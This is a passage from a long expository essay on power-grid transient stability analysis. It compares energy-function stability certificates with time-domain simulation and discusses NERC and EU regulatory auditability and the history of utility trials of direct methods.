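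Transfer conductances between generators are not always small. Lines lose little of the power they carry, but many models treat consumers as resistors and merge them into the network, which raises these conductances. In the data Vu and Turitsyn used for a standard three-generator grid, the conductances are 16 to 19 percent of the lossless part. Vu and Turitsyn dropped them and replaced each connection with a lossless one of the same overall strength.

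### Controls, relays and direct-current links

A voltage regulator adjusts the current in a generator's rotor to hold the generator's voltage steady. It draws on its own power supply, so it can add energy to a swing as well as remove it. The generator itself is easier to include in a classical energy function. Giusto, Stankovic and Ortega showed that, under widely accepted assumptions, a full generator model satisfies an energy balance that makes this possible. They studied the effects of voltage regulation and resistance with a numerical example.

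Regulators also have limits, and their behaviour changes abruptly when they reach one. This is a difficulty even for some methods that don't use an energy function. *Beyond Energy Functions and Numerical Integration* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the derivatives of a grid's motion at a single instant to predict whether the grid will survive a fault. On a test grid of three generators, the method correctly distinguished a fault lasting 0.25 seconds, which the grid survived, from one lasting 0.26 seconds, which it did not. But the method needs smooth equations, so the paper leaves out the controllers' limits, which an engineer can add to a simulator with a line of code.

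Protective relays raise a different problem because an energy function describes only one network, the one that remains after the breakers clear the fault. If the generators swing far enough apart, the currents between them grow large enough to trip other relays, and the network changes again mid-swing. The new network has its own operating point, passes and energy function. A proof would have to show that no such change leaves the grid with too much energy. Vu and Turitsyn reasonably left relays out because their proof covers only moderate angles.

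Solar and wind plants add more switching, because many disconnect themselves when the voltage stays low for too long. Mishra, Thorp and Centeno (2017), in *Estimating Relevant Portion of Stability Region using Lyapunov Approach*, point out that a grid with such plants has to return to equilibrium and stay within limits on the way. They considered energy-function methods not yet adequate for this, but thought other Lyapunov methods handled it fairly well.

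The comparison with a spring does not hold for direct-current links, because the power on such a link depends on its control system, not on the angle between its ends. *Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems via Occupation Measures* (2018) lists these links among the devices that complicate grid control, along with automatic protection schemes and phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between lines. Engineers have written energy functions for grids with direct-current links since at least 1981, but such a function has to match the controls on the particular link, and a change to those controls may require a new proof.

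### How a proof became an estimate

Without an exact function, engineers usually assume that the angles move in a straight line from their starting values, and calculate the loss term along that line. In the example of two generators, this means assuming that they move together, so the result is wrong if one moves first. Bretas, London and colleagues (2005), in *Smooth perturbation on a classical energy function*, wrote that the search for Lyapunov functions for lossy grids had so far failed, but that such approximations still gave good estimates of critical clearing times.

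The estimates are usually good, but they are no longer guaranteed. In the 145-bus test of BCU, a fault at bus 58 had a true critical clearing time of 0.51 seconds, and the method gave 0.59, an error on the unsafe side. Chiang and colleagues found that BCU had identified the correct controlling unstable equilibrium point and that the error came from the energy function. A group of generators was pulling away along a path that was far from straight. In the team's experience, the energy function was usually less accurate in such cases.

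An error of 16 percent at half a second does little practical harm, because breakers act much sooner. An older method made errors at the shorter times that matter in practice. It takes its critical energy from the point where the path crosses the ridge, without going on to find the pass. For a fault at bus 12, in a version of the model that kept the loads separate, it gave a limit of 0.16 seconds when the true limit was 0.085. The method would have accepted breakers that cleared this fault in the usual tenth of a second, even though they would have been too slow.

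### The dispute over BCU

BCU finds its pass using the reduced equations, so it depends on the reduced and full grids having the same passes on the edges of their stable regions. In a discussion printed with the 1994 paper, Murthy and Pavella of the University of Liège objected that the theory behind this step required engineers to neglect transfer conductances. With the conductances included, the function in the paper was no longer an energy function, and they doubted that the method would always find the right point. They also argued that direct methods in general became unreliable on large, heavily loaded grids with complicated faults. They recommended the extended equal-area criterion, which Pavella had helped to develop.

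Chiang and colleagues replied that all their simulations had included transfer conductances, and that the theory covered them too. They stated a theorem that the two grids have matching equilibrium points if every transfer conductance is below a certain positive number, but did not say how large that number is for any actual grid. The theorem also requires a "one-parameter transversality condition" for the matching points to lie on the edges of both stable regions.

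The proof needs this condition because it turns the reduced equations into the full ones gradually, by moving a parameter from 0 to 1. Wherever the paths that leave one pass meet the paths that lead into another, the two sets must cross rather than merely touch, at every value of the parameter. If they touch at some value, the passes on the edge of the stable region can change, and BCU may then find one that is not on the edge of the full grid's stable region.

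A clean crossing is a safe assumption for a single set of equations, because it fails only by coincidence. It is much less safe over a range of settings, just as two cars on a road are unlikely to be level at one chosen instant but quite likely to be level at some point during a journey. In *Generic properties, one-parameter deformations, and the BCU method*, Paganini and Lesieutre (1999) showed that the assumption fails for a large range of the values that describe a grid. They concluded that BCU cannot be justified by arguing that failures are coincidences.

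Their result removed a proof without showing that the method gives wrong answers. Llamas, De La Ree Lopez and colleagues (1995) had already found wrong answers while testing energy methods for real-time stability prediction. *Clarifications of the BCU method for transient stability analysis* reports swings that BCU classified as stable but that turned out to be unstable. The two criticisms are strong together because these counterexamples show that the missing guarantee matters in practice, though they don't show how often BCU fails.

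Even the theory that had seemed settled needed correction. Chiang, Hirsch and Wu published the basic theorem on the edge of a stable region in 1988. According to Wu and colleagues, Fisher and colleagues later found a flaw in one step of the proof. They strengthened the theorem's assumptions, and with those changes the conclusion still held.

### What RTE found in 2026

RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, recently tested the extended equal-area criterion, the method Murthy and Pavella had recommended. RTE increasingly runs its stability studies in real time, because it has become difficult to work out limits in advance that are both simple and not too cautious. It wanted a fast screening method, and tried this one because machine learning had had limited success on its operational data. The method represents the whole grid as a single generator connected to a very large grid,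 then compares the two areas as in the one-generator example.

Engineers at RTE wrote an open-source version and compared it with the company's standard simulator on real cases from the French grid, with more than 2,000 buses and 400 synchronous machines. With certain precautions, screening could cut the total computing time by about half, a useful saving but well short of the roughly 90 percent that the Tokyo figures imply.

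They also found that the method was unreliable for two kinds of fault, those in which protective devices act at different times and those in which the breakers cut a large generator off from the rest of the grid. As far as they knew, nobody had documented these failures before. Both probably occur because the method represents the grid as one generator and one post-fault network, which is hard to do when the network changes in stages or part of it is disconnected. The method dates from the late 1980s, so the failures were found only after more than three decades, through a systematic comparison with simulation.

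Direct methods can run on large grids, as the Tokyo program did on 12,000 buses, but the modelling burden means they no longer come with a proof. An operator that replaced simulation with BCU or the extended criterion would exchange a detailed calculation for a rougher one, and would still need simulation to find where the rougher one fails. This may explain the operators' choice better than the methods' conservatism does, because it would apply even to a method that never rejected a safe case. Simulation models leave things out too, but an engineer who discovers a missing component can add it without finding a new proof.

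### Computer searches for a certificate

Since about 2000, researchers have tried to recover the proof by having a computer search for the function. One technique, sum-of-squares programming, uses the fact that a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, the polynomial 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it is never negative. The computer searches for a polynomial V such that both V and its rate of decrease, within some region, can be written in this form. This search is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably if it is small enough. The grid's equations contain sines and cosines, so engineers first replace these with new variables and add equations that relate the variables to each other.

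The technique can include losses, and it does not need an energy function derived from the physics. Mishra and colleagues applied it to a three-generator grid model that included transfer conductances. They shaped the search to follow the path of a particular fault, which raised the estimated critical clearing time from 0.37 to 0.44 seconds. They chose that fault because they knew the ordinary estimate was weak there. The change made no difference for a second fault.

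Size is the main limitation. To test whether a polynomial of degree four is a sum of squares, the computer works with a matrix that has a row for every product of up to two variables. Three generators need six variables and 28 rows, and ten generators need 27 variables and 406 rows. For the 400 machines in RTE's study, the matrix would have about 720,000 rows and 500 billion entries. *Stability and Control of Power Systems using Vector Lyapunov Functions* (2015) reduces the work by certifying small parts of the grid separately and then proving that the grid is still stable when they interact. The paper demonstrates this method on three generators and six loads.

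Vu and Turitsyn reduced the computation needed for the search by using the structure of the equations. In a lossless grid, the only nonlinear terms are the sines of the angle differences. As long as the angles stay moderate, each of these terms lies between two straight lines. Any function that decreases for everything between the lines must also decrease for the sine. This gives a whole family of Lyapunov functions, including the classical energy function, and the computer can pick one that suits a particular fault. In a test with three generators, the grid's energy after the fault was 0.494, above the critical energy of 0.196, so the classical test could not show that the grid would recover. Another function in the family proved that it would, and a simulation showed the same result.

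Their largest test was a grid of 39 buses and ten generators, for which a laptop found a function in about 2.5 seconds. That time does not include finding the threshold below which the function guarantees recovery, and the least cautious way of finding it becomes very slow as the grid grows. The model also held voltages constant and ignored losses. *Synchronization stability of lossy and uncertain power grids* (Vu and Turitsyn, 2017) extended the approach to grids with losses. The two researchers had expected that step to be easy, and thought the hardest task was to find similar bounds for more detailed models of generators and loads.

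A third group of methods trains a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function V. Training penalizes the network only at sampled states where V fails to decrease, so V might still rise between samples. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which deals with power supplies for electric railways, addresses this by checking V on a mesh of test points. Let h be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest test point, and K the most that V's rate of change can vary per unit of distance. If V decreases faster than K × h at every test point, it must also decrease everywhere in between.

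This turns training into a proof, but the method uses an estimate of K, and the proof fails if that estimate is too low. The mesh also grows very quickly with the number of generators. With 100 points along each axis, it has 10,000 points for one generator's angle and speed, and 10³⁶ for ten generators, which have nine relative angles and nine relative speeds. Wu and colleagues note that neural methods give fast answers in operation but lack rigorous guarantees near the edge of the stable region, where operators most need them.

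### Grids run by inverters

Solar, wind and battery plants connect to the grid through inverters, whose software determines how they respond to a fault. Most inverters today are grid-following, meaning they measure the grid's voltage and adjust their own angle to match it. Grid-forming inverters set their own voltage and can imitate a generator's swing equation. According to *Stability Analysis in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026), a survey of the field, energy methods scale poorly to large and varied grids of this kind, because each energy function is specific to its model and there may be no systematic way to derive one.

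The measuring loop in a grid-following inverter can produce negative damping, which makes swings grow. When it does, an energy function that must decrease everywhere cannot work. Tang, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Local Energy Function-Based Power System Transient Stability Analysis*, relaxed the condition by letting the function rise within a small area around the operating point, and proved that this area shrinks as the grid settles. They tested the method on a modified 14-bus grid with both grid-following and grid-forming inverters. To make the mathematics manageable, they assumed that each inverter's fastest control loops act instantly, so that grid-following inverters always deliver exactly the intended current and grid-forming inverters always hold exactly the intended voltage.

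Real inverters often cannot do that during a fault, because their electronics would overheat. They limit their current instead, which changes how they exchange power with the grid while stability is at risk. Earlier energy methods for networks of grid-forming inverters either required the grid to stay within these limits or lost the guarantee that energy decreases. *An Energy-Based Framework for Transient Stability of Grid-Forming Converter Networks* (Zhou and Gu, 2026) presents a single function that provably decreases before, during and after current limiting. The network it models has no resistance, and its worked example has two inverters.

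The proof also depends on the kind of limiter. A conventional limiter acts like a resistor while it is limiting, which reintroduces the problem of losses. Zhou and Gu analysed a limiter that acts like an inductor, in line with grid-code guidance for these inverters.

Inverters also act so fast that the usual network models may be too simple. Most stability studies assume that line currents and voltages adjust instantly, but inverter controls work on timescales of a microsecond to a millisecond. *Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (Jiang, Lagoa and Li, 2025) includes these fast dynamics and proves that a grid settles into its synchronized state from any starting point, if such a state exists. Whether it exists is a separate question, which the paper identifies as the main challenge in operating a grid. The paper illustrates the theory with two machines.

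Inverters may nevertheless offer a way to lighten the modelling burden. Manufacturers could program them with the kind of limiter that Zhou and Gu's proof requires, whereas engineers cannot remove the resistance of a transmission line to meet a theorem's assumptions. This would help mainly with new equipment. Tang and colleagues consider it neither economical nor practical at present to convert existing inverters to grid-forming control, so any certificate would have to cover a mixture of old and new inverters for years to come.

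## Auditability: what a regulator can check

An operator with a certificate that covered every device on its grid would still have to satisfy a regulator who had no part in constructing the certificate. Auditability is an outsider's ability to confirm that someone did the required work and that the work supports its conclusion. Auditability differs from correctness. A planner may simulate 400 faults, document every run and pass an audit, even though all 400 runs share one wrong assumption about how air conditioners respond to low voltage. A veteran operator's hunch that a line is safe may be right, but an auditor cannot confirm it.

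Regulators may prefer simulation because they find it easier to audit. North America is a good place to test this idea because its planners work under detailed, enforceable rules about what they must study and what evidence they must keep.

### How the planning rules became mandatory

On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario tripped a heavily loaded line and set off a blackout that cut power to about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. In 1968 utilities founded the council that is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Compliance with its rules was voluntary for almost four decades. After a blackout on 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people, the US Congress passed a law in 2005 that provided for enforceable standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC in July 2006 as the body to write and enforce them,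 and the first set became mandatory in 2007.

The standard for planners is NERC's TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. It began as separate standards that took effect in 2005 and that NERC later merged. FERC sent drafts back in 2012 in a dispute over when planners may count on cutting off customers after a fault, and approved a merged version in 2013. The current version took effect in July 2023. Espino (2025), a compliance analyst, says in the presentation *TPL-001-5.1 Transmission System Planning* that auditors made planning and modelling a focus for 2025 because of concerns about growing demand.

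### What planners must study

Planners must maintain computer models of their part of the grid. The models have to include existing and planned equipment, forecast demand, commitments to carry power for others, and the generation needed to meet demand.

Every year, planners use these models to assess whether the grid will perform adequately in the future. To assess stability over the next five years, they study peak demand and a period of lower demand, each in one of those years. They vary assumptions such as demand or power transfers to see how much the results change. They also study planned outages and the loss of equipment that would take a year or more to replace. They can reuse studies up to five years old if the grid has not changed materially, and older ones if they can justify it.

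The standard sorts the contingencies into categories, starting with P0, the normal grid with nothing lost. The table summarizes the others and shows whether a plan may rely on disconnecting customers whom the fault does not cut off.

| Category | Event | May the plan rely on disconnecting other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The grid loses one generator, line, transformer or similar component | No, with narrow exceptions |
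| P2 | A line opens without a fault, or a fault occurs on a bus or inside a breaker | Depends on the event and the voltage |
| P3 | A generator is already out of service when the grid loses another component | No, with narrow exceptions |
| P4 | A breaker sticks while clearing a fault | Above 300 kV, only if the breaker ties two buses together; otherwise yes |
| P5 | Part of the protection system fails during a fault and has no equivalent backup | No above 300 kV; otherwise yes |
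| P6 | A line, transformer or similar component is already out when the grid loses another | Yes |
| P7 | The grid loses two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current link | Yes |

The narrow exceptions never allow a US planner to rely on disconnecting more than 75 megawatts of demand.

In P1 events, no generator may lose synchronism unless the breakers or an automatic scheme have disconnected it on purpose. In the other categories, a generator may lose synchronism, but the resulting swings must not trip any transmission equipment beyond the generator's own connection. In every case, oscillations must die out acceptably and voltages must recover within limits the planner has set in advance. Those limits must include a minimum voltage and the longest time the voltage may stay below it.

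Planners must also study some extreme events, such as a three-phase fault with a stuck breaker. If an event would cause cascading failures, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to adopt any. The rule is stricter for the events in the table. If the grid fails one of those tests, the planner must write a corrective action plan that lists the deficiency and the remedy, such as a new line or a faster protection system, and must review the plan in later assessments.

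### Could a certificate alone comply?

Requirement R3 covers the flows and voltages after the grid has settled, and R4 covers stability. Under both, studies "shall be based on computer simulation models using data provided in Requirement R1", meaning the data in the planner's own grid models.

Read literally, the sentence restricts the model but not the method. An energy test also uses a computer model of the grid, and the Tokyo program, TEPCO-BCU, simulates part of each case. A utility might therefore argue that such a program complies.

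The rest of R4 makes this argument hard to sustain. Planners must "simulate" the removal of everything that automatic controls would disconnect, including generators that trip on low voltage and lines that trip because of the swings themselves. They must also simulate devices such as voltage regulators and the controls of direct-current links. Energy functions have the most trouble including these features. Even a perfect proof of synchronism would not establish how quickly oscillations die out or how long voltages stay low, two things NERC also asks about. Someone could try to construct certificates for those properties, but the classical energy test does not supply them.

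A certificate alone would therefore almost certainly fail to comply. NERC's penalty scale supports this reading. Failing to base stability studies on computer simulation models is at the highest of its four severity levels, the same level as failing to study three or more categories of event. Failing to identify the contingencies for study as R4 prescribes is at the lowest.

The standard does allow certificates a supporting role. Planners need to evaluate only the events they expect to have more severe effects, and they can choose these by any method as long as they can explain their reasons. *Standard Application Guide TPL-001-4* (Erichsen, Kempf and colleagues, 2015), industry guidance for the previous version of the standard, gives rules of thumb based on factors such as how close the fault is to a generator and how much equipment it would disconnect. An energy test with a wide margin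 seems at least as good a reason for leaving a fault off the list as these rules.

NERC also lets planners deduce the results of some cases from simulations they have already run. If a study shows that the grid meets the criteria after a three-phase fault, the planner need not study the milder fault between one phase and the ground at the same place.

### One contingency from list to audit file

Category P5 shows what the audit examines in practice. *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, a presentation by compliance engineers Le and Kidney, attributes three significant disturbances between 2004 and 2008 to single points of failure. FERC asked for an investigation in 2011, and NERC eventually broadened P5 from failed relays to other parts of the protection system, including batteries and control wiring.

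Suppose a 345 kV line leaves a power station, and only one relay can detect a fault on it quickly. Normally the breakers clear a fault in a tenth of a second. If the relay fails, slower equipment further away has to clear the fault, say after half a second, and disconnects more of the grid.

The planner first learns from the protection engineers that the relay has no equivalent backup. The planner then adds a fault on the line, with the longer clearing time, to the list of faults to simulate and records the reason, for example that the fault is close to a large generator. If the simulation shows that the generator loses synchronism, the planner checks whether the swings would trip other lines. Erichsen and colleagues suggest using a generic relay model for this check if the actual settings are unavailable. If other lines would trip, the planner needs a corrective action plan. The plan could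 add a second relay, but Le and Kidney stress that NERC does not prescribe redundancy, so the planner can choose any remedy that makes the grid pass.

The planner's file contains the grid model, the list entry and the reason for it, the simulation results and the corrective plan. NERC requires planners to keep this evidence for three calendar years.

NERC's draft *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* (2017) shows how auditors would work through a file like this. The planner explains in its own words how it complies, then lists each supporting document with its title, version, date and relevant pages. The planner should highlight and bookmark the passages that prove compliance. For the yearly assessment, the auditor requests the current study and the three before it.

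For R4, the auditor has a list of points to confirm, including that:

- the planner based its stability studies on computer simulation;
- no generator lost synchronism in a P1 event;
- the studies included protection systems and automatic controls;
- the planner documented why it chose these contingencies.

The first point in the draft worksheet drops the word "models" from the standard's phrase, so an auditor who followed it would look for simulation and probably reject an energy test that used the same model without running a simulation. But the worksheet has no legal force of its own, and auditors must rely on the standard where the two differ.

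Under the draft's checks for R4, the auditor mostly confirms that the planner did certain things and recorded the results, and is never instructed to rerun a simulation. Le and Kidney describe a more thorough audit for P5. They expect documents that justify the clearing times, and they sample the planner's protection systems to test whether its method finds the components that lack a backup. In the example, an auditor who sampled the line could discover that the planner had overlooked the single relay and simulated a fault lasting a tenth of a second instead of half a second. The planner would still break no rule by omitting a fault that the standard does not cover.

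### European rules leave the method open

European law gives operators more freedom. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires operators to run a contingency analysis of the live grid at least every 15 minutes, comparing flows, voltages and other measurements with their limits. Article 38 covers stability separately. *Dynamic Security Assessment (DSA)* (2017), a guide from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, quotes the article as it stood shortly before the Commission adopted the regulation. In that version, each operator must assess stability at least once a year, and operators that carry out a joint assessment must agree on the scenarios and contingencies.

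The article's rules for choosing methods also determine when operators must carry out studies, without naming a technique. If lines would overload or voltages would leave their limits before the grid became unstable, long-range studies are enough. If stability is the tighter limit even with all equipment in service, operators must study it at every stage of operational planning and reassess it after significant changes.

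Article 39 of the regulation, in *Part II Operational Security*, sets a test that an energy method could meet. Where a fault could make a wide area unstable, the breakers must clear it in less than the critical clearing time that the operator has calculated. BCU and the extended equal-area criterion both calculate this time. They would not cover all of dynamic stability, because ENTSO-E's *3rd DSA Stakeholder Workshop* also includes frequency problems and small growing oscillations in that category. But neither article would stop an operator from using an energy method for loss of synchronism.

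Even so, the 2017 guide assumes that operators will simulate. It recommends that they exchange the data needed to run time-domain simulations of all or part of the European grid, and much of its technical advice concerns how to set up such simulations and interpret the results. European operators favour simulation without a legal requirement to use it, so such a requirement cannot fully explain why operators choose it.

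### Testing the argument from auditability

The argument that grid operators rely on simulation because regulators can audit it has three premises: regulators need evidence that an outsider can repeat, simulation supplies it, and formal stability certificates do not.

The North American documents support a weaker version of the first premise. Auditors need dated records they can inspect and trace back to their inputs. Being able to repeat a study is useful in a dispute, but the draft worksheet does not make repeating studies a routine part of the audit.

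Simulation supplies evidence of this kind, but the evidence takes work to check. According to ENTSO-E, a single run can produce hundreds of megabytes of data and a large study can produce terabytes. This is too much to read in full, so auditors and operators depend on summaries. ENTSO-E also warns that operators with different software must align their models, step sizes and error tolerances before they compare results, and that even identical settings may not make the results comparable. It criticizes some operators' in-house programs for lacking transparency. Simulation's advantage is that its output consists of familiar quantities at particular times and places. An auditor can see that the voltage at a named substation fell to 65 percent of normal and stayed there for half a second, then compare this with the planner's limit. If the planner and the auditor disagree, another engineer can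 run the case again.

Checking a certificate can be much easier than checking a simulation, so the third premise is false as it stands. The checker does not have to repeat the search that produced the certificate. In the sum-of-squares method, a computer may need hours to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, but another program can multiply out the squares and compare the result with the original polynomial. That program has to control rounding errors, but the check requires no knowledge of power engineering. Regulators in some other industries already accept proofs as evidence.

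### Checking a proof and checking that it applies

A proof can be correct about a model and still establish nothing about the actual grid. Suppose a planner claims that the single generator from the first section survives a fault of 0.27 seconds. An auditor can confirm with a pocket calculator that, when the fault clears, the rotor is at 86.6 degrees and its total energy is 1.713, which is below the critical energy of 1.811.

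The critical energy was calculated for a connection that can still carry 2.0 after the fault. Suppose the breakers clear the fault by removing one of two lines, leaving a connection that can carry only 1.4. The rotor has gained 0.879 in kinetic energy, but the weaker connection can absorb only 0.415 before the rotor reaches the new unstable equilibrium point, so the generator loses synchronism. The planner's arithmetic was correct, so the auditor would have found the error only by comparing the model with the network.

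A simulation that used 2.0 would have been wrong in the same way, so this mistake is no reason to prefer simulation. Both methods depend on the grid data, so an auditor has to check those data whichever method the planner uses. Le and Kidney do this when they sample protection systems. Separate NERC standards cover the data and whether the models match measured behaviour.

Certificates are harder to audit because they usually need assumptions beyond the data. Vu and Turitsyn's early certificates assumed constant voltages and a network without losses. An auditor would need to know whether these simplifications could make an unstable system appear stable, which a compliance engineer could not judge from a checklist.

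Some conditions are hard even for specialists to check. In the dispute over BCU, no entry in an audit file could have settled whether a particular grid had small enough resistance or satisfied the transversality condition.

The third premise is therefore true only in a modified form. An auditor can check a certificate's proof, but often cannot check that the proof applies. Auditability thus depends partly on the modelling burden. A certificate for the simulator's own detailed model would need no extra simplifications. The auditor would check the data as before and use a program to check the proof, which would probably be easier than reviewing hundreds of simulations.

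### What the documents leave open about motives

The documents show that North American planners must simulate and that auditors look for records they can inspect, but not that NERC requires simulation because of those records. TPL-001-5.1 gives no reason for the requirement and does not mention certificates. The severity levels fit the auditability explanation, since an auditor can easily see whether a planner used simulation but needs judgement to decide whether the planner chose the right faults. They fit other explanations equally well, for example that NERC considered a study without simulation worthless.

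It is also possible that nobody seriously considered an alternative to simulation. The industry had been simulating faults for decades before the standards became mandatory. Erichsen and colleagues, who worked for utilities and a grid operator, define stability analysis as the study of effects that "can be simulated with dynamic power system software". Engineers who define stability analysis this way could have written simulation into the rule without comparing it with proof. If so, the rule reinforces the industry's choice of simulation but doesn't explain it.

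## Institutional inertia: what happened when utilities tried certificates

Engineers who define stability analysis as simulation may be following habit. Institutional inertia means keeping a method after a better one has become available, even though switching would be worth the cost. A utility that refused to spend $5 million on adopting certificates would be showing inertia if the change saved $5 million a year, but it would be right to refuse if the change saved only $100,000 a year.

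The 1980s and 1990s are the fairest period in which to check whether inertia kept certificates out, because energy tests were then fast enough for control rooms, at least in principle, while simulation was still too slow. If inertia was the reason, we would expect that utilities never tried certificates, or that they dropped them even though they worked better than the existing offline limits.

### The trials of 1986 to 2000

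Utilities have tried stability certificates. In *Dynamic Security Assessment Utilizing the Transient Energy Function Method*, El-Kady, Tang and colleagues (1986) applied an energy function to part of the grid of Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility. They calculated the energy margin, which is the critical energy minus the grid's energy when the breakers clear the fault, and how fast this margin changes as power flows change. They used both figures to estimate the stability limit.

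The single generator from the first section shows why this is useful. For a fault lasting 0.23 seconds, with the turbine supplying 0.8, the energy margin is 0.686. The margin shrinks by 4.77 per unit of extra turbine power, so it should reach zero at about 0.8 + 0.686/4.77 = 0.944. Solving the equal-area equations exactly also gives 0.944. An engineer with only a simulator would have to run the fault at several power levels to find this limit. On a large grid the estimate is less exact, and El-Kady and colleagues tested its accuracy.

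In *Stability Analysis of Power Systems by Lyapunov's Direct Method*, Pai and Sauer (1989) wrote that after nearly four decades of research the method was "on the verge of being implemented" for assessing stability online. They had some grounds for optimism, because researchers better understood the edge of the stable region near the controlling unstable equilibrium point and were adding more realistic models of generators and networks.

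Three years later, *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (Balu, Bertram and colleagues, 1992) reported that no online method for this kind of analysis had proved practical on a large grid. Control-room computers could check only the steady conditions after a fault, on the assumption that the generators stayed in step. The paper's first suggestion was to run the existing simulations on faster and cheaper computers. It also described energy methods as promising, but noted that they could assess only the first swing. Fouad, a co-author, had worked on the Ontario Hydro trial, so this was not the view of people hostile to the method.

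The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, supported DIRECT, a program that used the energy function. Rahimi, Lauby and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluation of the transient energy function method for on-line dynamic security analysis*, tested a pre-release version on data from real utilities. They investigated several problems with using the method online, suggested solutions, and concluded that it had a place alongside others. EPRI came to present the program as a filter. The version 4.0 manual, in the catalogue entry for EPRI's *Prototype on-line dynamic security assessment (DSA) program*, describes its purpose as selecting and ranking contingencies.

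The most ambitious trial was at Northern States Power, a utility in the American Midwest whose grid included four direct-current systems and two static var compensators in an area where stability was a serious concern. In *Incorporation of HVDC and SVC Models in the Northern State Power Co. (NSP) Network*, Jing, Vittal and colleagues (1995) had to develop more complicated models of this equipment than earlier work on energy functions had used. They tested the method on a reduced model of the grid with 273 generators and 2,217 buses, and the results agreed closely with those from EPRI's simulator, ETMSP. The modelling was therefore manageable, but adapting the method to one utility's equipment took a research project.

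*On-line implementation of transient stability assessment in an energy management system* (Ejebe, Jing and colleagues, 2000) then described building EPRI's stability software into the utility's Siemens control system. The software was to check the grid at regular intervals, whenever an operator asked, and after any significant change. By 2005 the vendor reported that it had installed the software and demonstrated it to the industry, but that the software was "no longer in use".

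*On-Line Transient Stability Assessment Scoping Study* (Vittal, Sauer and colleagues, 2005) includes that report but gives no reason. The product combined an energy function with full simulation, so its end is not evidence about certificates alone. The vendor also said that the product could not represent relay operations and that a typical run on a 10,000-bus grid took ten minutes. The utility had meanwhile become part of Xcel Energy, and a merger can end a software project for reasons unrelated to the software's merits.

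These trials count against the simplest version of the inertia explanation, that utilities refused to consider new methods, because the utilities spent years fitting one to their own equipment. Inertia could still explain why the discontinued tool was dropped if it had outperformed its replacement, but nothing in the survey suggests that it did.

### What vendors sold and what operators wanted in 2005

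Vittal and colleagues sent questionnaires to the six companies and research groups they had identified as suppliers of online transient stability tools, and all six replied. The table groups the tools by method.

| Method | Suppliers | Customers or users they named |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the extended equal-area criterion | 2 | ERCOT, MISO, the Tennessee Valley Authority and others, though some had not yet installed the tools |
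| Simulation with an energy function | 2 | Tokyo Electric, Mexico's national power company and Commonwealth Edison; formerly Northern States Power |
| Single Machine Equivalent, which applies the equal-area test to simulated motion | 1 | Test facilities in Greece and Italy |
| Simulation alone | 1 | None |

Five of the six suppliers combined direct methods with simulation, and none offered a direct method without it. The only tool that relied on simulation alone had no customers. Suppliers and buyers had evidently found direct methods useful as part of a simulation program.

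Besides filtering the contingency list, a direct method can save time in such a program by stopping a simulation once the outcome is clear. If an energy test shows after two seconds that the generators will settle, the program can skip the other eight seconds of a ten-second run. All six tools could stop clear cases early, although not all used an energy test to do so.

Ten members of the university consortium that sponsored the survey also answered questions about what they wanted in a tool. Most were utilities or grid operators, but they included the equipment maker ABB and Hydro-Québec's research institute. All ten wanted a filter to choose the critical contingencies and wanted the tool to represent relay operations. Nine wanted the modelling capabilities of a conventional simulation program, two of them with qualifications. The tenth feared that so much detail would slow the tool down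 and make its models harder to maintain.

The survey is good evidence that operators valued detailed models, but weaker evidence that they rejected certificates. Its question about filters covered only their use before a full simulation, and it had no question about whether members would accept a proof of stability as the final answer.

One member's answer does sound like inertia. The member wrote that it was "not sure the business is ready" for stability limits that updated automatically in real time, and it wanted the tool to inform operators, who would then decide what to do. But this reservation applies to automatic limits from any source, including a simulator. Another member, which already had an online tool, listed bad measurements as its hardest problem, followed by maintaining and expanding its grid model. A utility would face these problems whether it used simulation or certificates.

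*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a more recent report from a US national laboratory, describes similar caution in control rooms, where operators are "skeptical of new technology" and demand extreme consistency, reliability and accuracy. Most US operators come from field crews or from running reactors and shipboard power plants, and few have the mathematical training of the engineers who design their tools. When a problem arises, they typically think of one remedy, imagine how the grid would respond, and check their expectation against a computer study.

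A simulated voltage curve fits this way of working better than an energy margin of 0.686 does. But the caution is also reasonable, because operators who need an answer every half hour have good reason to distrust a tool that occasionally cannot provide one. NERC requires transmission operators to assess the reliability of the grid every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues found that in practice they do so every five, which leaves time to repair a model if the software fails.

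### The Energy Department's project

In October 2012, Michigan State University began another attempt to bring Lyapunov methods into the control room, with funding from the US Department of Energy. The screening tool that Mitra and colleagues developed was meant to sort contingencies and recommend remedies, such as shifting production between generators or disconnecting some consumers. It would also update its analysis as new measurements arrived.

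The team tested the tool on a simulated grid based on Southern California Edison's network. Florida State University ran the simulation on special hardware that could represent up to 286 buses in real time. The simulation sent artificial measurements over the internet to Michigan, where the tool chose a remedy and sent commands back. Security restrictions kept the results for the utility's network confidential, so the published demonstrations used standard test grids.

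When the project ended in December 2016, utility staff had reviewed the prototype, and its developers considered it "potentially ready for wider testing and commercialization". Their summary of the results lists no installation at a utility, so the project did not get as far as Northern States Power had 16 years earlier. There is no evidence that anyone has deployed the tool since.

One of the project's aims was to assess stability at real-time speed without "massively parallel" computing. That would have been a strong selling point in the 1990s, but by 2016 MISO had been running its stability simulations in the control room for four years, and a utility that wanted faster answers could buy more processors.

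### Simulation becomes fast enough

In the 2005 survey, two suppliers reported that their programs could simulate a grid at or near real time. One said its program took 13 seconds on an ordinary 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor to compute ten seconds of behaviour for a grid of 6,000 buses and 1,400 generators. The other said its program took five seconds to compute five seconds of behaviour for a grid of 5,000 buses and 400 generators.

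These are the suppliers' own figures, and the first came from the supplier without customers. Simulation times also depend heavily on the model. The detailed simulations in the Tokyo Electric test, published the same year, took 46 times as long on a grid with twice as many buses. In 2005, simulation was fast enough for some control rooms but not others.

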